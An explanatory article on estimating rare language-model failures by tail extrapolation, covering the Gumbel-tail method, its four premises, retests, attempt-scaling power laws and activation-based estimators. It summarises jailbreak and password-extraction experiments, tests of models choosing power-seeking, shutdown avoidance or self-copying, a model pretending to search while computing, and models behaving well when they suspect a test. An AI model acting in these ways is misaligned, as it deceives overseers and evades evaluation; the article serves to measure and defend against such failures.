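# When smooth tail extrapolation fails for rare model behaviours

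## Rare failures and the limits of testing

Tail extrapolation estimates how often a rare event happens from data that contain no example of it. A statistician measures some quantity many times, looks at how quickly values become less frequent as they get larger, and extends that pattern past the largest value in the sample. Engineers have long used it to plan for floods and storms. AI safety researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some of the failures that worry them most are too rare to turn up in a test.

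A developer may test a model on a few thousand inputs before release, and the public may then send it billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs will almost certainly be absent from the test but occur in use. Extrapolation can be used to estimate how often such a failure will occur, but it assumes that rare failures continue the pattern of more common behaviour. If a different process inside the model produces them, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the test data look regular.

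### Basic terms

A query is one input to the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. The input distribution describes which queries arrive and how often. If 3% of a chatbot's queries are requests for medical advice, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 30 of them. Failure rates depend on this distribution as much as on the model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in 100 and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then 0.03% for the general public and 1% for a clinic that asks it only medical questions. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) takes this point from traditional software engineering, where the input distribution is called the "operational profile".

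In this literature, a behaviour is a property that an answer either has or lacks, such as containing usable instructions for making a poison. A person or program judges whether the answer has it, often using a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use an automatic judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

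Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one query can receive many different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If 3 out of 1,000 answers to the same query show it, the estimate is 0.003. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. The measure is useful because it turns a yes-or-no outcome into a continuous quantity. Two queries that both drew a refusal on the first try may have elicitation probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0000001, and that difference helps predict what will happen at larger scale.

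The survival function and the tail quantile describe how elicitation probabilities vary across queries. The survival function gives the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. Conversely, the tail quantile gives the level that only one query in n reaches. In an invented model, 9,900 of every 10,000 queries have an elicitation probability of one in a million, 99 have 0.001, and one has 0.2. The survival function is then 1% at the level 0.0001 and 0.01% at the level 0.01, while the tail quantile is 0.001 for n = 100 and 0.2 for n = 10,000. Forecasters mostly work with a rescaled version of the elicitation probability p, the elicitation score −log(−log p), which turns 0.001 into −1.93 and 0.2 into −0.48. The score rises whenever p rises, so rescaling doesn't change the order of the queries or the fraction above any given query.

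Throughout, m is the number of queries a developer tests (the evaluation size), and n is the much larger number the model will receive in use (the deployment size).

### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the model usually handles the query well and only an unlucky sample goes wrong. Angell and colleagues tested how common this is using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on a few answers per request, but less safe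 after 1,000.

A failure can also be rare because the query that triggers it is rare, even though the model gets that query wrong nearly every time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found this pattern in school arithmetic. They turned word problems into templates, varied the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each, and tested models on all of them. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from versions with a single cup of water in the ratio, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues also had each model answer several times and took the majority answer, which removes accidental slips. As they increased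 the number of votes, the remaining failures clustered more tightly on particular inputs.

Both kinds of failure can yield the same average failure rate, and a test that samples one answer per query cannot distinguish them. Suppose two models each fail once in 100,000 answers. The first has an elicitation probability of 0.00001 on every query. The second always fails on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest. If an evaluator samples 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 random queries, ten million answers in all, the first model will show about 100 failures. The second has a 99% chance of showing none, because the sample probably contains no query on which it fails. Repeated sampling gives much information about failures that are rare on every query, but almost none about failures confined to rare queries. Real models have both kinds of failure, in proportions an evaluator does not know beforehand.

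### How far direct testing reaches

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run queries drawn from the input distribution and count the failures. Often there are none. If the true failure rate is r and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in m tests is (1 − r)^m, which is close to e^(−rm). This chance drops to 5% when rm is about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures in m tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/m.

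With 1,000 tests and no failures, the bound is 0.3%. A model that fails at just under that rate would fail nearly 3,000 times in a million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for a serious harm. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. Measuring a small rate takes even more tests than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes about ten million samples.

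In the simplest case, according to Zhao, the bound also requires independent draws from the same distribution that the system will face in use, a system that stays the same, and an accurate judge of failure. The ten million answers in the example above were not independent draws because they covered only 1,000 queries, so for the fraction of queries that reliably fail, the bound remains 3/1,000. A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies when the judge of failure is a grader that misses half of the harmful answers.

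OpenAI has taken direct estimation about as far as anyone currently has. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take de-identified conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, which they compare after release with the share flagged by the same graders in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

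The forecasts are useful for moderately rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, and it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The paper attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

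The limit set by sample size has no such fix. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000 replies, all well above one in a million. Williams and colleagues calculated in advance that their sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, or roughly one conversation in 35,000. This threshold is nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they required ten occurrences before counting on their audit to notice a new behaviour and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would appear works out to just under 10%.

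More computing power lowers these floors only in proportion to the number of queries run. Past conversations also represent future ones imperfectly. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. If a new capability leads people to make new kinds of requests, even an unlimited supply of old conversations would not include them.

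### What a forecast is a forecast of

"The risk at deployment" can mean several things, and Jones and colleagues separate three.

The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries, max(p₁, …, pₙ). It matters when somebody who finds an effective query can send it again. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, so it counts the queries that produce the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once when each of the n queries receives one answer:

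1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The invented model from above shows how differently the three respond to scale.

| Quantity | 1,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | usually 0.001 (0.2 in about one sample in ten) | 0.2 |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk, averaged over samples | 3% | practically 100% |

An evaluator who ran 1,000 queries once each would see no failures 97% of the time. In a deployment of a million queries, the same model would fail about 31 times. About 20 of those failures would come from the 100 worst queries, 10 from the next 9,900, and one from the remaining 990,000. Risk can also be spread evenly across queries. If each of a million queries had a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure would still be 63%, though no single query would stand out as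 dangerous.

Jones and colleagues argue for forecasting the tail quantile, since the other quantities follow from it. The tail quantile for n is itself the forecast of worst-query risk. If the tail quantile for some n′ equals τ, the behaviour frequency is 1/n′. To forecast aggregate risk, they combine the forecast quantiles with the elicitation probabilities they have already measured.

### Extrapolating to a failure and searching for one

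A developer who cannot wait for a rare failure to turn up can go looking for it. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, does this, and so do algorithms that adjust a prompt step by step until the model gives way. A successful search produces a concrete example that the developer can study and fix. It does not by itself produce a frequency. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, give the reason: an automated red team shifts its sampling towards prompts that work, and so loses the connection to any independently specified input distribution. (Importance sampling can restore it by reweighting the results, provided that the searcher knows how far the sampling departed from that distribution.)

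Software engineers encountered the same distinction long ago. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults discovered may therefore be a poor measure of reliability.

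An unsuccessful search for failures is even harder to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why a model might pass red-teaming and still fail later. Users may try things that the red team did not think of, or search with more resources, and a capable model might behave well precisely when it suspects a test. The paper suggests treating the red team itself as a process that generates inputs and asking how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one, a probability that can be above zero even if the team has found none.

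Extrapolation tries to estimate the probability of a rare failure without an observed example of it. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the highest elicitation scores in an evaluation, which they call the "Gumbel-tail method", and they acknowledge that this replaces one kind of assumption with another. A search can miss a failure by testing the wrong queries, or find one too rare to matter in practice, whereas an extrapolated estimate depends on how untested queries relate to tested ones.

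## The smooth tail assumption and the forecasts built on it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with values rarer than any in a sample. Its two central theorems show why a few high scores can carry information about even higher ones, but the forecaster must still assume a good deal.

### Two theorems about extremes

Suppose someone draws n values independently from one distribution, records the largest, and repeats this many times. The recorded maxima have their own distribution, which moves upward as n grows. To compare its shape across values of n, statisticians subtract one constant from the maxima and divide by another, both depending on n. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of the rescaled maxima settles into a fixed shape other than a single point as n grows, that shape is one of three types.

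| Limit type | Upper tail of the original values | Examples | Effect of ten times as many draws on the largest value, in the simplest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | usually thins out faster than any power of the value | exponential, normal, lognormal | adds a constant amount |
| Fréchet | thins out like a power of the value | Pareto | multiplies it by a constant |
| Weibull | stops at a finite maximum | uniform, beta | shrinks the remaining gap to the maximum by a constant factor |

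The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the values above a high threshold. As the threshold rises, the amount by which a value exceeds it comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The fraction of these excesses larger than x is then

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ goes with the Fréchet type and a negative ξ with the Weibull type. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which goes with the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the survival function is then a straight line, which makes this the easiest case to extrapolate.

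Both theorems require the tail above a threshold, once rescaled, to approach a fixed shape as the threshold rises. Most textbook distributions of continuous quantities meet this condition. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, fails it because a single whole number holds a large share of the remaining probability, no matter how far out in the tail one looks.

Neither theorem specifies how far into the tail the limit becomes a good approximation. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, yet its tail keeps curving when probability is plotted on a log scale. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through these two points on that plot predicts that one value in a million will exceed 5.38. The true level is 4.75, and only about one value in 27 million exceeds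 5.38. The theorems also allow extreme values to come from more than one source, since a distribution can satisfy them even if a rare second component alone determines the limit.

### Four premises

The smooth tail assumption is the premise that events rarer than any observed continue the pattern of the largest observed values. For a forecast from m tested queries to n deployment queries, it breaks down into four parts:

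1. The tested queries and the deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. The scores have a regular tail, so that one of the three limit types applies.
3. The highest scores in the evaluation already lie where the limiting shape is a good approximation.
4. No new source of high scores appears between the rarest level that the evaluation reached, about one query in m, and the level that the forecast concerns, one query in n.

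An evaluator can sample real traffic to get closer to a common distribution, but small mismatches may still matter. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and got substantially different probabilities from different prompt distributions.

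Regularity is a mild requirement for smoothly varying scores. It is harder to establish whether the evaluation has reached the limiting region, though a larger sample can at least show whether the tail is still bending. The tested scores cannot be used to rule out a new source that contributed none of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the assumption similarly. A straight-line forecast needs the logarithm of the survival function to stay nearly linear out to the deployment level. It also needs a test set that includes the kinds of input with the highest deployment scores. They argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

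### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m queries and convert it into the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p). This maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so any extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability. They then take the ten highest scores and pair each with an estimate of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a plotted example that this estimate is i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points therefore span a single factor of ten, from about one query in 100 to about one in 1,000.

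Through these points Jones and colleagues fit a line by ordinary least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the survival function, and the slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. By definition, a fraction 1/n of queries exceeds the tail quantile Q(n). Putting Q(n) into the equation gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with log n − b, which does not follow from the previous step. Schwarzer and Niekum give it with log n + b. The forecast elicitation probability is then e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Equivalently, −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), so it falls as a power of the number of queries.

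Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.001 at one query in 100 and 0.01 at one in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and on the fitted line it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 0.046 for one query in 10,000, 0.13 for one in 100,000 and 0.26 for one in a million. About one query in 47 million should elicit the behaviour more than half the time. In this example, a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.6. With the minus sign in the formula, the forecast for one query in a million would be 0.99, not 0.26, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint that was not used to produce the published results.

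### Reasons to expect a straight line

Extreme value theory permits three types of limit, and Jones and colleagues use an analogy to give an intuitive reason for expecting the Gumbel type. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. The average loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of text or computing power used in training. Picking the most dangerous of n queries is also a form of optimization, in which each extra query is like an extra training step. The negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability might therefore fall as a power of n, which would give a Gumbel tail.

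This is weak support. Random queries do not build on one another, whereas training adjusts a model in response to its errors. Worst-query risk also depends on a single query, while the training loss is averaged over a lot of text. Finally, the proposed power law in n is very close to the straight line it is supposed to justify.

Jones and colleagues add that a Gumbel limit is a more general assumption, since the maxima of many distributions tend towards it. That is true, but a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line across several orders of magnitude. The normal distribution, for example, has a Gumbel limit but does not produce such a line. The method Jones and colleagues use for comparison assumes that the elicitation scores are normally distributed, and its forecasts differ greatly from those of the straight line.

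A better argument applies to queries that elicit the behaviour almost every time. Let L = −log p, where p is the probability that a query elicits the behaviour, and define the query's score as −log L. L approaches 0 as p approaches 1. If the fraction of queries with L below a small value ℓ shrinks in proportion to ℓ^c, then the fraction with a score above ψ is proportional to e^(−cψ), and the logarithm of that fraction is a straight line in ψ with slope −c. This requires some queries to have p arbitrarily close to 1. If no query can raise p above 0.3, the scores have a ceiling, and extending the line far enough will predict scores above it. Many of the probabilities that Jones and colleagues forecast were also far too small for this argument to apply, so the main evidence for their method is how well it performed.

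### Forecasts of dangerous answers

To test for misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and wrote a short target answer for each. They then used a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tuned to help rather than refuse, to generate 100,000 queries per substance from a fixed prompt. They removed queries that contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker would not know it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

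In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce the exact target sentence, or its key word given the words before it. Either can be computed in a single pass through the model, without sampling any answers. This made it practical to measure the "true" risk of large deployment sets, but it also meant that the forecasts covered only particular wordings of a harmful answer.

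The researchers split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used only the evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set, then compared the forecast with the measured value. The comparison method, which they call log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores and calculates the expected maximum from it. The two methods assume different distribution shapes and also use different data, since the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

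The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, including those from a separate test of misaligned choices. An error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
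| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk in the misuse tests were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% came within a factor of ten of the measured value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Among forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten.

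Increasing the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error of the Gumbel-tail method by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but that of the log-normal method by only 0.08. One would expect this if the larger samples reached further into a regular tail. But the longest forecasts rest on the fewest comparisons, because 100,000 queries yield only one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

The Gumbel-tail method had its clearest advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues used the key-word probabilities, set the threshold at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and made a forecast only when fewer than one query in m crossed it. The log-normal method was off by a factor of more than 4,000 on average, because a moderate underestimate of the highest scores leads to a very large underestimate of how many queries cross a high threshold. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of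 about six. Averaging its forecasts over many evaluation sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4, which means that much of the error came from chance variation in which ten scores a sample contained.

They used 1,000 queries to forecast aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000. They had only 100,000 queries per substance, so they built the larger deployments by drawing the same queries repeatedly. As a result, queries too rare to appear in the original 100,000 could not affect the result.

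The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word anywhere. This comes closer to measuring whether a user would get useful instructions. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 to each where fewer than ten queries had produced any hit. They excluded any substance for which an initial check found a query with an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

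The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict worst-query risk over at most 10,000 deployment queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In probability, it was 0.172 according to the paper's main text and 0.12 according to its appendix. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave errors of 0.47 orders of magnitude and 0.29 in probability. The highest scores fell on a roughly straight line for many substances, but not all.

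In the cases where no evaluation query reached 0.5 but some deployment query did, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a warning before the first reliable jailbreak. But a method that tends to overestimate will score well on such cases, so its false-alarm rate matters as much as its hit rate.

The test of misaligned choices used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own data elsewhere. Each question had one misaligned option and one acceptable option. The researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the misaligned option. They generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 domains, such as sales or medicine, with 15 tones and several levels of detail.

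Errors were much smaller here, partly because many of the probabilities were already high. When no evaluation prompt gave the misaligned option a probability above 0.5, the Gumbel-tail method's average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 orders of magnitude, while the log-normal method's was 0.28. On scores that combined ten questions at a time, neither method was clearly better. The Gumbel-tail method had the smaller error in orders of magnitude (0.10 against 0.14), but the log-normal method had the smaller error in plain probability (0.06 against 0.07).

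Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose whether a red team with a fixed budget should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### What these tests could not show

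The experiments drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same pool, so they met the premise of a common distribution by design. That pool was also unusually uniform. In the main misuse tests, one model following one prompt wrote all the queries for a given substance. In the test of misaligned choices, each domain supplied about 5% of the system prompts, so even a sample of 100 had a 99% chance of including any given domain. Real users differ much more in what they ask and why, and some of their purposes are far rarer than one in 20.

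The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, which Jones and colleagues attribute to the cost of measuring larger deployments. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because each factor of ten is a short step on a logarithmic scale. But a short step can still reach queries unlike any in the test. If a separate mechanism responded to one query in a million, a pool of 100,000 queries would have about a 90% chance of containing none that triggered it. Both the evaluation and the measured "truth" would then miss the mechanism, and the forecast would look accurate.

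The researchers also did not plant a separate mechanism in a model to test whether their method would miss it. They acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they suggest testing the fit of each extreme value distribution and adding uncertainty estimates. Those steps would help with a tail that bends or with noisy data, but they would use the same tested scores.

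Later work by Angell and colleagues supports parts of the approach. They judged whole answers for harm instead of measuring the probability of a chosen target sentence, and they report that extreme value theory let them predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. This removes one artificial feature of the original misuse tests, but it does not show that the same pattern would continue in a much larger and more varied deployment.

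### A retest on less uniform prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum examine why Gumbel-tail forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is noise, which would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, because a line fitted to only ten scores is imprecise. This noise also pushes forecasts upward on average. The method treats the highest of m scores as a one-in-(m + 1) event, but on the line's logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too quickly. For a perfectly straight tail, a line through ten scores and a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the one being forecast.

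The bias grows with the length of the forecast, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' observation that their own overestimates did too. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on the bias as a safety margin, since its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. It comes from the arithmetic of fitting the line and includes no allowance for unseen kinds of failure.

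The remaining error depends on the model. The forecast tends to be too low if scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. A rare kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation can also make the forecast too low, by an amount that depends on how far its scores lie above the line.

To test the method on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic in WildChat. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they fitted a line to the top 50 scores from 250 prompts and used it to forecast the highest score among another 2,050. The forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was too low by a factor of about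 60, even though it covered only about eight times as many prompts. They chose this example for its large error, but the typical error over 200 random splits of the same prompts was still a factor of about 30.

This is the most serious evidence against applying the method to ordinary traffic without further checks, because the method tends to overestimate when the tail is straight, yet every forecast here was too low. The test does not establish why the forecasts were low. A steadily bending tail and a kind of prompt missing from the sample would both lower the forecast, and the behaviour, the models and the source of the prompts all differed from those in the original study. The test also used only one collection of prompts.

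A second experiment comes closer to deliberately adding a separate source of failures. Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small model a password and told the model never to reveal it. Nearly all the test prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, written from four families of templates. The other 0.32% ended in text that a search algorithm had optimized to make the model leak the password. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

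As intended, the forecasts tended to be too low. In a version with a stricter system prompt, the typical error for one password was more than five orders of magnitude. The experiment shows that a line fitted to common attacks can badly underestimate a rare, stronger one. However, the rare element was a type of prompt, and the researchers did not train a hidden response into the model. Each evaluation also used only 44 prompts, so the experiment cannot show how accurate the forecasts would be for a developer with thousands of tests.

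Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The method requires scores for deployment-sized sets, and they tested it only on kinds of input covered in training. They also caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

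### Power laws in repeated attempts

Related forecasts concern an attacker who tries the same request many times. Earlier studies had found that after k attempts at each of a set of problems or harmful requests, the negative logarithm of the average success rate is roughly ak^(−b), for some constants a and b. A developer could measure this curve over a few hundred attempts and extend it to many thousands.

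The regularity is puzzling, because no single request behaves this way. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. They traced the power law to the differences between requests. Easy requests soon succeed, so after many attempts the average depends on those with very small p. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average chance of total failure becomes proportional to

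∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. With b = 0.5, for example, making four times as many attempts halves the share of requests that still resist. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero. The result explains an exception in the earlier data. Meta's Llama 3 8B had no group of highly resistant requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

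Forecasts of repeated attempts therefore depend on the lower end of the distribution of p, while the Gumbel-tail method depends on the upper end. Both must estimate a part of the distribution that the sample cannot resolve. If a request has failed 10,000 times out of 10,000, its success probability is probably below about 3 in 10,000, but the data do not show how far below. Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests in this unresolved region and use a fitted distribution to estimate how they are spread within it. On artificial data that followed a known power law, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of an ordinary line fit. But if some real requests could never succeed, the success rate would level off while the forecast continued towards 100%.

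Even without such a group, the fitting method can bias a forecast. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a beta distribution fitted to binned success rates is consistently biased downward, because the bins are wider at small values. Forecasts also cannot rely on single attempts alone. In tests of jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that the ranking of attack methods could reverse as the number of attempts grew. An attack that looks weaker on the first try may become more dangerous if its success rate rises faster with repetition.

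## Estimates from activations, intermediate levels and altered models

The Gumbel-tail method uses only the scores of tested queries. Other estimators fit a distribution to the model's activations, approach the rare event through a series of less rare ones, or sample from altered inputs or an altered model and then correct for the change. These estimators can estimate the probability of events that plain sampling would need millions of runs to observe. They do not need a straight tail, but each needs some link between the rare behaviour and more common behaviour. That link can be absent when a separate mechanism produces the rare behaviour on a few inputs and leaves the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged.

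### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test for checking estimates of very small probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers (successive stages of computation). These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a score called a logit for every possible next token. The researchers always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the same input always gives the same output and all the randomness comes from the choice of input.

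They generated inputs of 21 to 34 tokens from eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled English words and fragments of Python code. Each method estimated how often a model would output one particular token, the target. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion (2^32) random inputs through each model for each distribution. They then chose targets, usually 256 at a time, with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 (2^16) times. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 0.7% chance of producing a target with a probability of one in ten million at least once.

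The "true" values are imprecise at the bottom of this range. Parulekar and Liu (2026), who reuse the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a one-in-a-billion target appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Its measured probability therefore has a standard error of about 48%.

### Fitting a distribution to activations

As a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to these numbers, or to the logits the model computes from them, and uses the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour.

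The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each sampled input. It then fits a normal distribution to these shortfalls and calculates the probability of a shortfall of zero or less. If the average shortfall is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations below the average, so the estimated probability is about one in a billion.

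Suppose that a trigger, present in one input in ten million, makes the model output the target. The true probability is then about 100 times higher than the estimate. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 99.3% chance of containing no triggered input, in which case the average and standard deviation don't change. Even if the sample did contain one, the estimate would rise by only about 1%, because the method uses just the average and standard deviation, and one value in 65,536 barely changes either.

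Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses more of the information in the activations. It works on the last list of activations before the logits, which has 512 numbers in these models, and goes through five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and collect the activations.
2. Rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average activation that would make the target the output, and call its direction d.
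4. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along d, and a remainder b.
5. Add every a to every b, including those from different inputs, and count the share of the n² sums that would give the target.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion sums, enough in principle to resolve a probability of one in a billion. An algorithm can count the successful sums without checking each one, so the method takes little more computation than running the model on the original inputs.

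The gain depends on the target needing a contribution from both parts. In Wu and Hilton's example, the two parts, a and b, are normally distributed, and the target appears only when their sum is very large. The method then needs roughly 1/√p samples to detect an event of probability p, compared with 1/p for plain sampling. For an event with a probability of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the target depends on a alone, there is no gain, because a large a is equally common among the sums and the original samples.

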